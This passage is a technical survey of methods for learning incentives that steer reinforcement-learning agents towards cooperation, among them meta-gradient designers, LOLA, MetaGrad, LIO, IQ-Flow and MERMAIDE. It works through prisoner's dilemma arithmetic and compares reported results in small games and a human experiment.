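Each term multiplies two quantities: how a change in the incentive would change the agent's next step, and how much welfare rises when the agent moves in a given direction. The sum is a *meta-gradient*, the derivative of a later outcome with respect to incentives, taken through the agents' learning updates. The designer moves $\phi$ a small step along this gradient, the agents make their own updates, and the process repeats.

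In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a bonus $b$ for cooperating, welfare is $2+2p+2q$ if the players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Each player cooperates a quarter of the time, so welfare is 3. The formula does not include $b$, so the direct derivative of welfare with respect to $b$ is 0.

A player's probability of cooperating changes with its parameter $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)=0.1875$. Each player's next step is therefore

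$$\Delta\theta = 0.1875\,\eta\,(b-1)$$

Welfare rises by $2\times0.1875=0.375$ for each unit by which either player's $\theta$ increases. After both players have taken their steps, it is about

$$3 + 2\times 0.375\times 0.1875\,\eta\,(b-1) \approx 3 + 0.14\,\eta\,(b-1)$$

The derivative with respect to $b$ is $0.14\,\eta$, or 0.0014 with a step size of 0.01. This is small but positive, so the designer raises the bonus even when it is below 1 and the players are still learning to defect.

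The signal depends on the players still varying their behaviour. When both cooperate with probability $p$, the derivative is $4\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$. At 1% cooperation, it is about 360 times weaker than at 25%, so a designer that starts after the players have settled on defection will learn very slowly.

### Why the designer needs a cap or a cost

In the example, the derivative is the same for every value of $b$, so a designer that followed it would raise the bonus forever. Baumann and colleagues therefore cap each incentive at 3 in either direction. A cap alone allows a lot of waste, because bonuses of 3 for each of two cooperators total 6 a round, while moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises welfare by only 4.

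The designer's objective also includes a cost, which is a weight $\alpha$ times the length of the vector of expected incentives, so a fine of 2 counts as much as a bonus of 2. This makes sense if fines are costly to impose, as with policing, but might not if the designer keeps the money.

With this cost, the cheapest incentive changes as the players learn. A fine for defecting shifts a player's next step exactly as much as an equal bonus for cooperating, since only the difference between the two actions' payoffs matters. But the designer pays the bonus with probability $p$ and imposes the fine with probability $1-p$. At 25% cooperation, a bonus of 2 costs 0.5 per player on average, and a fine of 2 costs 1.5. At 95% cooperation, the bonus costs 1.9 and the fine 0.1. The bonus is cheaper until cooperation reaches 50%, after which the fine is cheaper.

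The designer in the experiments learned this on its own. It first rewarded cooperation, then stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection. As defection became rare, the amount it handed out per round fell towards zero.

The weight $\alpha$ in those experiments was 0.0002. At 25% cooperation, the predicted benefit of a slightly larger bonus is about 20 times its cost. The same formulas imply that increasing the bonus is worthwhile until the players cooperate about 91% of the time, and increasing the fine is worthwhile until about 99%.

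### Results in three small games

Baumann and colleagues tested the rule on the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a stag hunt, with two players who each initially cooperated 25% of the time. All three games pay each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In their Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator gets 2, so a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating against a defector. In their stag hunt, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

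| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No designer | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Designer with exact gradients | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 further episodes with the designer switched off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Designer that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Designer with estimated gradients | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

After the designer is switched off, cooperation lasts in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium, and decays in the other two games. In Chicken, it decays much faster in some runs than in others, and the results varied by about 29 percentage points between runs.

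A designer that can only redistribute has to take from one player whatever it gives to the other. Baumann and colleagues suggest that this works badly in the stag hunt because the designer needs to make joint cooperation more attractive and joint defection less so, which transfers between two players who act alike cannot do. But if a lone defector had to give 1.5 to the lone cooperator, cooperating would be the better choice against either action. Seven nearly perfect runs and three total failures would produce the average of 69.2% and the standard deviation of 45.3 points, so the designer probably found such a transfer in most runs and was too slow in the others. In this stag hunt, a player who cooperates alone adds nothing to welfare, so the look-ahead signal fades even faster than in the prisoner's dilemma as the players drift towards defection.

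In the last row, the designer estimates the gradients from sampled play instead of knowing them exactly. It has to multiply two noisy estimates, one for each factor in the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, it achieved much less cooperation than the designer with exact gradients and gave out more incentives, an average of 3.31 per round compared with 0.77. Estimation did the least harm in the stag hunt, probably because rough incentives are enough to get the players past the point where their base rewards alone lead them to cooperate. The designer still gave out about ten times as much there as it did with exact gradients.

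The method also worked in a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, who learned to cooperate with high probability when the designer was present and to defect when it wasn't.

### Influencing an opponent without payments

Baumann and colleagues adapted their rule from *learning with opponent-learning awareness*, or LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA player cannot pay anyone. It chooses its own policy with an eye to how the opponent will learn from it, and its update is

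$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

where $\delta$ is its own step size and $\eta$ the opponent's. The first term is ordinary learning. The second has the same structure as the designer's rule: how player 1's policy redirects player 2's next step, times what that is worth to player 1. The designer's rule has no first term because welfare does not depend directly on its parameters.

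In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the second term is zero. Defecting earns the opponent exactly 1 more whatever player 1 does, so player 1 cannot influence what the opponent learns. LOLA needs repeated play, in which a player can respond to a defection by lowering the opponent's payoff in later rounds. A designer, unlike a player, can change the payoffs directly.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player $-1$ for mutual cooperation and $-2$ for mutual defection. Two ordinary gradient learners averaged $-1.98$ per round, and two LOLA players averaged $-1.06$. The LOLA players usually learned *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But LOLA is self-interested. When a LOLA player faced an ordinary learner, the LOLA player got $-1.28$ and the ordinary learner got $-1.54$.

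Each LOLA player assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA players play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the result "arrogant" behaviour, in which each player expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. *LOQA* (2024) summarises two fixes. One makes the players' assumptions about each other consistent, and the other blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has better convergence guarantees. A central designer avoids this problem as long as the agents really are ordinary learners. If they anticipate the designer's revisions, as the agent that defected to raise its future bonus did, the designer bases its updates on a wrong prediction.

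### MetaGrad: the same idea in larger environments

Baumann and colleagues' rule works well when a policy is a single number. But Yang and colleagues report that it became numerically unstable when they extended it to Markov games, where states change over time. Their 2021 method, MetaGrad, replaces the formula for the agents' step with a copy of the agents' update.

The incentive function is a neural network with weights $\phi$ that reads the state and all the agents' actions and outputs incentives. One iteration goes as follows:

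1. The agents play an episode $\tau$ and receive their base rewards plus the network's incentives.
2. Each agent updates its policy. The designer runs a copy of this update and stores it as a formula, so that the new parameters $\hat\theta_i$ remain a function of $\phi$.
3. The agents play a new episode $\hat\tau$ with their updated policies. Yang and colleagues call it the *validation trajectory*.
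4. The designer measures its own reward in $\hat\tau$ and works backwards through the stored updates to find how a change in $\phi$ would have altered it. It also subtracts the gradient of what it spent in $\tau$.
5. The designer adjusts $\phi$, and the agents learn from $\hat\tau$ in the next iteration, so the validation trajectory requires no extra play.

For agents that learn by policy gradient, the stored formula in step 2 is

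$$\hat\theta_i(\phi) = \theta_i + \eta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i^t\mid s^t)\; G_i^t(\phi)$$

where $G_i^t$ is the discounted reward that agent $i$ collects from time $t$ onwards, incentives included. A larger incentive for an action raises $G_i^t$ whenever the agent takes that action, and the update then makes the action more likely. The gradient in step 4 applies the chain rule:

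$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_i \big(\nabla_\phi\hat\theta_i\big)^\top\, \nabla_{\hat\theta_i} J(\hat\tau) - \nabla_\phi\,\psi(\tau)$$

Here $J$ is the designer's expected reward and $\psi$ is the cost of the incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives almost the same $0.14\,\eta$ as before. However, MetaGrad evaluates the second factor at the agents' updated policies, using experience those policies produced, whereas Baumann and colleagues evaluate it at the old policies. In a complicated environment, a small policy change can lead agents into situations they have not met before, and old experience gives little information about what happens there.

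Yang and colleagues also limit how much one batch of experience can change the incentive function. They take this method from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that clips its objective so that changing an action's probability beyond a set range does not improve the objective further. They show that the argument behind PPO also applies to the designer, because the agents' updated policies are a function of $\phi$.

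The base rewards can follow any rules, but the agents' total rewards must be differentiable with respect to the incentive. This condition holds when the incentive is added to the base reward.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

Escape Room is a small game that is hard for selfish learners. Each of $n$ agents can be at a starting point, a lever or a door. An agent that goes through the door gets 10, but the door opens only if $m$ others pull the lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The designer can give an agent a reward between 0 and 2 for an action.

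With five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the designer can get at most about 26. Three agents collect 30 in total, the other two lose 1 each, and the designer pays those two slightly over 1 each to make pulling worthwhile. MetaGrad reached this optimum, as well as the optimum of about 40 in a game with ten agents, five of whom must pull the lever. In a two-agent version, it paid the lever-puller just over 1 for most of training, and its payments to the agent that left through the door fell to zero.

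Yang and colleagues compared it with designers that used ordinary reinforcement learning, some choosing from a short menu of payments and others any amount in the range. One of eight independent runs succeeded, and it had the same random seed the researchers had used to tune the method. The threshold makes the designer's problem worse, because if the bonus for pulling the lever is below 1, nobody has a reason to pull it, the door stays shut and the designer gets no positive reward to learn from. The ordinary designer's disadvantage was much smaller in a tax simulation, where agents earn something at any tax rate.

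Cleanup is a grid world in which agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Waste builds up in a river, and the more there is, the fewer apples grow. An agent can clear waste only at the river, away from the apples, so an agent that cleans leaves the apples to the others. With MetaGrad, one of two agents received incentives to clean while the other harvested. Their total reward came close to that of a single policy trained to control both of them. With the ordinary designer, the agents cleaned occasionally and then immediately competed for the apples that appeared.

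### Agents that pay one another

MetaGrad is the centralised version of LIO, an earlier method introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020). LIO has no central designer. Instead, every agent learns both an ordinary policy and an incentive function that gives rewards to the other agents. Each agent trains its incentive function to raise its own base reward, minus the rewards it gives out, after the recipients have learned from them. The calculation is the same as in MetaGrad, except that each agent pursues its own interest rather than the group's.

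Pairs of LIO agents came close to full cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and groups of two and three solved Escape Room. In Cleanup, one agent became a cleaner and the other a harvester that paid it. At several points during the first 35,000 episodes, the harvester paid much more for cleaning that removed waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it was paying for misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had "forgotten" the difference because the cleaner no longer missed. If so, a learned incentive function is reliable only for behaviour that the agents still sometimes try, and a newcomer might find ways to collect payments without doing useful work. In Escape Room, forcing the agents to keep exploring kept the incentives accurate.

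An agent can also use LIO purely for its own gain. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded the other for cooperating and then defected against it. The pair's total reward was close to $-3$, compared with $-2$ for mutual cooperation.

The size of a learned incentive also depends on the scale of the rewards it was learned for. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is multiplied by 4, the players face the same dilemma but need a bonus above 4 to cooperate, so a designer that can give at most 3 fails. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested several methods while the scale of the rewards drifted during training. With LIO, agents cooperated much less in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the Coin Game and a harvesting game with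 12 agents, but cooperation held up in a four-player Coin Game. Tokens of a fixed size did worse, and in some cases led to less cooperation than no incentives at all. The common practice of rescaling rewards during training does not help, they point out, because it leaves the ratio between incentives and base rewards unchanged.

Their alternative, DRIVE, has no incentive size to learn. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus that reward. The lowest reply is added to the first agent's reward, and the neighbours' rewards are adjusted the opposite way. When one player keeps exploiting another in the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps their payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier, the lone defector ends up with 0 and the lone cooperator with 4, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the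 other player does. This remains true when all payoffs grow or shrink together. In the experiments, DRIVE sustained cooperation under every kind of drift, apart from brief dips when the rewards were close to zero. However, it depends on honest replies, and an agent that reports a false difference can have a neighbour punished without cause.

### When the agents' parameters are hidden

Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested a central designer that cannot see the agents' parameters and must instead use models trained to imitate their behaviour. The drop from 98.7% to 61.3% in Baumann and colleagues' experiments came only from estimating gradients, and the designer could still see the players' parameters.

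The best evidence comes from agents that influence each other. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in their Coin Game, where each of two agents gets 1 for taking any coin but loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. When the agents could read each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when each agent had to rely on a learned imitation of the other, while taking coins indiscriminately would give about 50%. One difficulty is that different network weights can produce identical behaviour, so an agent cannot recover the true weights by watching. LIO agents that had to estimate each other's policies did better, solving both of the smaller Escape Room games, though more slowly. But those policies are much simpler, and the agents still knew each other's observations and rewards.

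*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) drops the model of the agents' learning. Its designer records the agents' actions and rewards, then uses *offline* reinforcement learning to estimate each action's long-run value for the group, for the agent with incentives, and for the agent without them. Offline reinforcement learning can evaluate better policies than the ones that generated the data. Where the best action for the group differs from the best action for the agent, the designer adjusts the incentive until the group's best action is also the agent's. The designer still uses a meta-gradient, but takes it through updates to its own value estimates rather than through the agents' policies.

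The method works if agents eventually find the actions that earn them the highest reward, so it doesn't need to assume how they learn or predict their next step.

Guresti and colleagues found that IQ-Flow removed both greed and fear from all three small games used by Baumann and colleagues. In Escape Room with five agents, it reached the optimum faster than MetaGrad. With ten agents, IQ-Flow reached the optimum again, but their own implementation of MetaGrad did no better than having no incentives. They could not reproduce the success Yang and colleagues reported, which suggests that MetaGrad is sensitive to tuning or implementation.

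In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow's best runs matched agents that shared all their rewards, while MetaGrad fell slightly short and rewarded the harvester unnecessarily. IQ-Flow's performance became erratic late in training, when the agents' policies drifted away from what the designer had learned. Guresti and colleagues fixed this by restarting the agents from scratch every 1,000 episodes, which is usually impossible outside a simulation. They then froze the trained incentive function and gave it to new agents, who learned faster and earned more reward than agents that shared their rewards. This is a better test than performance during training, because the incentives could not adapt to the new agents' mistakes.

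### When the agents learn differently

All the methods that differentiate through an agent's update require the designer to know what the update is. In MetaGrad's experiments, the agents all used policy-gradient methods or close relatives. Yang and colleagues also derive a version for *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates the value of each action and favours the higher-valued ones, but give no results for it.

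A wrong model of the agents does not always mislead the designer. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma jump straight to their best reply, their actions don't change until the bonus passes 1. A designer that wrongly expects gradual learning will still correctly raise the bonus. But the error matters when the designer weighs benefits against costs, because the predicted benefit is proportional to the assumed step size $\eta$. A designer that thinks its agents learn ten times faster than they do will overestimate each payment's benefit tenfold and pay too much. If it gets only some agents' step sizes wrong, it will also spend its money on the wrong agents.

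### The cost of a short look-ahead

A designer that looks only one update ahead ignores any benefit in later rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with 25% cooperation and a step size of 0.01, raising the bonus by 1 costs the designer an average of 0.5 this round and raises welfare after the next update by only 0.0014. The increase in cooperation would have to last about 350 rounds to repay the cost, so a one-step designer that counted its payments in full would offer nothing. Baumann and colleagues' designer pays because its cost weight is only 0.0002.

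The LIO paper also warns that the cost could push incentives to zero before their effect on the recipients is large enough to measure. It suggests that the designer could hold its incentives fixed and differentiate through several updates in a row. MetaGrad allows for this, but all its reported experiments use a single update. In MetaGrad's tax simulation, the designer at first made incomes almost equal. This raised measured welfare immediately, but productivity then collapsed before the designer changed course.

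Yang and colleagues defend the short horizon by arguing that only the final incentives matter. Finding the agents' best response to each intermediate incentive takes a lot of computation and may not even give the designer a better direction. This argument is reasonable when the designer can train in a simulation and discard the early rounds, but weaker when the designer learns on real agents and cannot discard the results. At the other extreme, Thoma and colleagues differentiate through a predicted equilibrium, which ignores the learning period entirely.

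### Doing without the agents' updates

Papers from 2026 avoid differentiating through the agents' updates. Wei and colleagues let the designer adjust its payments and a set of predicted policies together, requiring each predicted policy to earn its agent as much as the best response would. They prove that this converges to a point where no small change helps the designer, although better solutions may exist further away. Their designer must know each agent's decision problem, including its rewards. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a designer for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs that learns the agents' preferences from their noisy responses while steering them.

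Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, need neither the agents' preferences nor their learning rule. Each agent $i$ chooses a number $x_i$, such as how much electricity to use, and the designer charges $p_i$ per unit. The designer watches the agents' current choices and changes the charges by

$$p \leftarrow p + \beta\,\nabla\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the social cost and $\beta$ is a small step size. It raises the charge on any activity that society would like less of. Suppose a factory that pays no tax would emit 4 tonnes of a pollutant, each 1 of tax per tonne cuts this by 1 tonne, and the social cost is $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$. The designer raises the tax in proportion to $x-1$ and stops at a tax of 3, when emissions reach 1 tonne. It never has to find out how strongly the factory responds, only that a higher tax reduces emissions.

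When several agents affect one another, the same rule still moves the charges in a direction that lowers social cost. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that it reaches the social optimum if the agents' learning rule converges to the equilibrium for fixed charges and the designer adjusts the charges more slowly than the agents learn. The designer also needs to know a range of charges that is safe to search.

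The proof requires that every set of charges lead to exactly one equilibrium, which shifts smoothly as the charges change. Electricity use or traffic might roughly meet this condition. The prisoner's dilemma does not, because each player always gains 1 from defecting, so the player's best choice flips abruptly when the bonus passes 1. The stag hunt also fails because it has more than one equilibrium.

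## What can a designer do when it does not know how the agents learn?

A designer can use the charging rule of Vasileiou and colleagues without knowing how the agents learn, but the rule's guarantee doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. In those games, how much the designer has to pay depends on how the agents learn.

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma follow the *natural policy gradient*, a common learning rule. It multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is how much better than average the action pays, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A bonus $b$ for cooperating raises the log-odds of cooperation, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $\eta(b-1)$ per round. Going from 25% to 99% cooperation requires the log-odds to rise by 5.7, which takes a bonus of about 2.1 over 500 rounds with a step size of 0.01. Players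 who learn half as fast need a bonus of about 3.3, and a bonus of 2.1 would only get them to 85% cooperation. A designer that doesn't know the step size will either miss its target or pay too much.

Such a designer can practise on simulated learners beforehand, watch the real ones for clues, or do both.

### Training over whole learning lifetimes

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, score a designer on everything it earns while its agents learn, from their first random policy to their last update. One round of training goes as follows:

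1. Draw new agents with random policies.
2. Let them play repeatedly while the designer's policy stays fixed. After each game, every agent takes a gradient step on its own reward.
3. Add up the designer's reward over all these games.
4. Change the designer's policy to raise that total, then start again with new agents.

If $\phi$ is the designer's policy and $\theta_t$ the agents' policies after $t$ updates, the designer maximises

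$$\bar R(\phi) = \sum_{t} R(\phi, \theta_t)$$

where each $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on $\phi$ through the agents' learning. Unlike a designer that looks one update ahead, this one counts the benefit of a payment up to the end of the lifetime.

One version computes the gradient of $\bar R$ by differentiating through every update in the lifetime, so it needs full access to the agents' learning and the rules of the game. The other version uses *evolution strategies*, a form of trial and error. It adds random noise to the designer's policy, runs a whole lifetime with the altered policy, and repeats this many times. It then shifts the policy towards the alterations that earned most:

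$$\nabla_\phi \bar R \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \epsilon_k\, \bar R(\phi + \sigma\epsilon_k)$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the noise in trial $k$ and $\sigma$ is its scale. The formula contains nothing about how the agents learn, so it would work with any learner that the designer can run many times from the start. However, it requires far more experience than the gradient version. In the small games below, the gradient version used 10,000 lifetimes of 50 updates each. The trial-and-error version ran 256 lifetimes for each of these, or about 2.6 million.

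Balaguer and colleagues tested both versions on 12 symmetric games with two players and two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma. In these games the designer is one of the two players. It cannot make payments, so it influences the other player by making its own next move depend on the last round, as tit-for-tat does. They compared the designer with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defecting, and the gradient version also with LOLA. In 11 games the trained designer did as well as the best alternative, and in the prisoner's dilemma it did clearly better. However, the score counts only the designer's own reward, so it doesn't distinguish a designer that quickly taught its partner to cooperate from one that took advantage of its partner.

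Their resource-sharing game is closer to incentive design. Each of four participants receives some money and decides what fraction to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the designer divides it among the participants, aiming to maximise their average earnings. If it divides the pool equally, a participant gets back only 0.4 of each unit they contribute, so selfish participants learn to keep their money. The designer sets the shares with a small neural network trained on 5,000 simulated lifetimes of ten rounds each. The network led to higher earnings than equal shares, random shares, or shares proportional to either the amount each participant contributed or the fraction of their money they contributed.

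One of those alternatives, sharing in proportion to absolute contributions, already makes full contribution the best choice, because each unit contributed returns 1.6 units whatever the others do. No rule can do better once the participants have finished learning, so the trained designer's advantage must come from the learning period. With the step size in these simulations, a participant who starts with 0.3 units of money would raise its contribution by only 18 percentage points in ten rounds under the proportional rule. A designer can speed this up by making payouts respond more sharply to contributions.

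### The test with people

Balaguer and colleagues then tried the resource-sharing game on 236 groups of four people, recruited online and paid partly according to their earnings. Each group played ten rounds with equal shares and then ten rounds under each of two other rules, which could include the trained designer's. The designer had been trained only on simulated gradient learners and did not adapt to the people. Groups still earned more under its rule than under the alternatives, much as in the simulations.

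Many people dropped out. The software replaced their choices with random ones so that the others could continue. Before the analysis, the researchers deleted those random choices, which made up 39% of all responses.

Deleting the random choices doesn't undo their effects, because the people who stayed had received payouts that depended on those choices and may have changed their behaviour in response. The people who stayed may also differ from those who left. Someone losing money has more reason to quit, so a rule that drives out low earners could look better than it is. The experiment is encouraging because a policy trained on very crude simulated learners seems to have worked on people at all. But with so much data missing, the size of its advantage is unreliable, and ten rounds is a short time to learn.

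### Preparing for many kinds of learner

A designer that trains against one kind of learner may do badly against another. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a designer on different learners so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

Their agents face a *bandit problem*, which offers a choice of actions with unknown average rewards and has no changing state. There are ten actions and 200 rounds. The designer earns a point each time the agent chooses a particular target action, minus a penalty for intervening. An intervention of size 0.5 or 1 adds that amount to the target action's reward and subtracts it from the reward of every other action. Base rewards average between 0 and 1, so even the smaller intervention makes the target the best action in that round. The designer has to learn when intervening is worth the penalty.

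The best approach depends on how the agent explores. A *UCB* agent picks the action with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, so it explores mostly at the start. An *ε-greedy* agent never stops exploring, because it picks a random action in a fixed share ε of rounds and the action that looks best in the rest. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a UCB agent whose favourite action is worth 0.24 more to it than the target action. Intervening in each of the first 20 rounds influenced the agent more than intervening in every tenth round, at the same cost. When the gap between the two actions was 0.91, intervening in every tenth round failed altogether. Intervening early worked at first, but after the interventions stopped, the agent discovered its favourite action and abandoned the target.

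The designer has two recurrent neural networks, which carry memory from one round to the next. The first is a model of the agent that predicts its next action from its last action and the last intervention. It predicts actions rather than rewards because the designer sees only actions, and agents with different rewards can behave identically. The second network takes the same information plus the prediction and determines whether and how much to intervene.

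The designer trains the second network with *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which looks for a starting point from which one small update works well:

1. For each training agent, make a copy of the intervention network.
2. Run an episode with the copy and update it by policy gradient.
3. Reset the agent and run another episode with the updated copy.
4. Adjust the original network so that the updated copies earn more.

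In symbols, with $J_i$ for the designer's expected score against agent $i$ and $\alpha$ for the step size, the designer solves

$$\max_\phi \sum_i J_i\big(\phi + \alpha \nabla_\phi J_i(\phi)\big)$$

Unlike MetaGrad, this method differentiates through the designer's own update, so it doesn't need to know the agents' updates.

### Scores on unseen learners

The designer trained on 15 agents and was tested on 10 others. In the *zero-shot* test, it faced each new agent without practice. In the *one-shot* test, it practised with the agent for one 200-round episode, updated its intervention network once, and then faced the same agent reset to its starting state.

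The table gives average scores out of 200. Higher numbers after UCB and ε-greedy mean more exploration. The middle columns show simpler designers, which also had one practice episode. The last column is an unrealistic benchmark that is given the agent's next action in advance and intervenes only when that action isn't the target.

| Trained on → tested on | No intervention | Neither agent model nor meta-learning | Meta-learning only | Agent model only | MERMAIDE, zero-shot | MERMAIDE, one-shot | Knows next action |
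|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB 0.17 → UCB 0.17 | 3 | 119 | 133 | 123 | 148 | 154 | 173 |
| UCB 0.17 → UCB 0.67 | 12 | 77 | 77 | 75 | 89 | 87 | 126 |
| UCB 0.67 → UCB 0.17 | 3 | 103 | 124 | 100 | 115 | 132 | 173 |
| ε-greedy 0.1 → ε-greedy 0.1 | 3 | 115 | 122 | 115 | 133 | 138 | 156 |
| ε-greedy 0.1 → ε-greedy 0.5 | 11 | 22 | 12 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 62 |

MERMAIDE usually did best. Practice added little when training and testing used similar agents, but it helped more when the designer trained on very exploratory UCB agents and was tested on one that explored little. In the last row, the agent model accounts for nearly all of the benefit. An agent that acts randomly half the time will choose the target in at most 55% of rounds whatever the designer does, so a designer that can't predict its behaviour wastes a lot on interventions. When the designers without an agent model trained on such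 agents, they learned to stop intervening and scored between 2 and 11.

MERMAIDE failed more seriously when the agents' learning algorithm changed. After training on UCB agents with a setting of 0.42, it scored 103 without practice against an ε-greedy agent that explored 10% of the time, and 67 against one that explored 20%. It scored 8 against one of the more exploratory agents, no better than doing nothing, while a designer with an agent model but no meta-learning still had some success. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a designer should train on agents at least as random as those it will meet.

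The results also depend on the random seeds. In the one-shot test on UCB 0.5, after training on UCB 0.17, MERMAIDE averaged 129 over three runs and 108 over three others. Meta-learning alone scored 97, so MERMAIDE's lead was 32 points in the first set of runs and 11 in the second. The corresponding check for ε-greedy agents is unusable because the printed score for the second set is 133 at every level of exploration, but an agent that explores half the time can yield at most about 110.

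*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends agent models to groups. The designer infers hidden traits, such as skills, from each agent's behaviour, learns a model of how agents with those traits respond to its rules, and then trains in that model. In simulations of taxation, team coordination and facility placement, it earned more reward than standard methods while using less real experience. However, the method's theory assumes that each agent's traits and way of responding are fixed, so it captures differences between agents better than it captures learning.

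### Inferring the learning rule while steering

Huang and colleagues give their designer only one run with the real agents, so it must find out how they learn while influencing them.

They assume *Markovian* agents, whose next policies depend only on their current policies and current rewards, including incentives. The update may be random, and the agents may coordinate. Agents that use natural policy gradient or ordinary gradient ascent are Markovian. The UCB agent is not, because its next choice depends on how often it has tried each action. If an agent remembers only its last few policies and rewards, the designer can treat that memory as the agent's current state, though this makes the problem larger.

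A designer that knows the learning rule needs only the agents' current policies and the time remaining. If it doesn't know the rule, it also needs to know how their policies changed after earlier payments. Suppose two players in the stag hunt now hunt 40% of the time. If they hunted 30% of the time a round ago, a modest payment will probably be enough, but if they hunted 39% of the time and received the same payment, they are learning much more slowly and need a larger one.

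The designer starts with a finite list of possible learning rules and looks for a strategy $\psi$ that chooses each incentive from the entire history. If the true rule is $f$, the strategy's expected score is

$$S_f(\psi) = \mathbb E\Big[\beta\, G(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\pi_t,u_t)\Big]$$

Here $G$ measures how good the agents' final policies are for the designer, $C$ is what the designer pays in each round, and $\beta$ is the weight on the final result. The designer simulates every rule on the list and picks the strategy with the highest average score. It doesn't retrain once it meets the real agents, because the strategy already specifies how to respond to whatever they do.

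The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, but for a short list the designer can summarise them without losing anything relevant. It keeps a probability $b_t(f)$ for each rule and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(f) \propto b_t(f)\; f(\pi_{t+1}\mid \pi_t,\, r+u_t)$$

The strategy then needs only these probabilities, the agents' current policies and the time. When the list of possible learning rules is long, Huang and colleagues divide the run into two phases. The designer first chooses the incentives that best reveal which rule the agents follow, then picks the most likely rule and steers the agents as if that rule were certain.

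### When steering is possible

No strategy helps if the agents cannot reach the desired behaviour in time. Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable strategy exists for agents that follow the natural policy gradient, provided that the designer knows this, has enough rounds and can make large enough payments. The agents can start from any policy that gives every action some chance. The proof chooses incentives that make each action's advantage proportional to

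$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_t(a)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the target policy. Because the learning rule multiplies $\pi_t(a)$ by the exponential of the step size times the advantage, this moves the agents straight towards the target. The agents may misjudge how good their actions are, as long as their errors are limited and their estimates point in the right direction on average.

A designer that doesn't know the agents' learning rule must also be able to identify it early enough. If some sequence of incentives reveals the true rule with high probability within $\tilde T$ rounds, and the designer can still reach the target from wherever the agents are at that point, then a good strategy exists for the whole run. The condition is easiest to meet when, at every possible policy, there is some incentive for which all the candidate rules predict clearly different responses. The number of rounds needed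 to identify the rule then grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rules.

### Steering experiments

In one test, two players in the stag hunt had a random step size that averaged either 0.7 or 1.0, and the designer didn't know which. Huang and colleagues compared a strategy that tracked the probability of each average with two strategies that each assumed a different one. The designer succeeded if the players ended within 0.01 of the highest possible total reward.

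| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Tracks both possibilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Assuming that the agents learned fast cost little, but usually failed when they learned slowly. The strategy that tracked both possibilities avoided most of the unnecessary cost when the agents learned fast, but still failed about one time in eight when they learned slowly.

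The designer was given the agents' step size in each round, but it could usually have worked this out from how far their policies moved, since it was also given the game and their exact policies. Access to exact policies is a more demanding assumption than access to the step size. In a grid version of the stag hunt, Huang and colleagues gave the designer recordings of recent play instead of exact policies. It still got agents with neural-network policies to hunt together, but in that test it had been trained on the same kind of learner.

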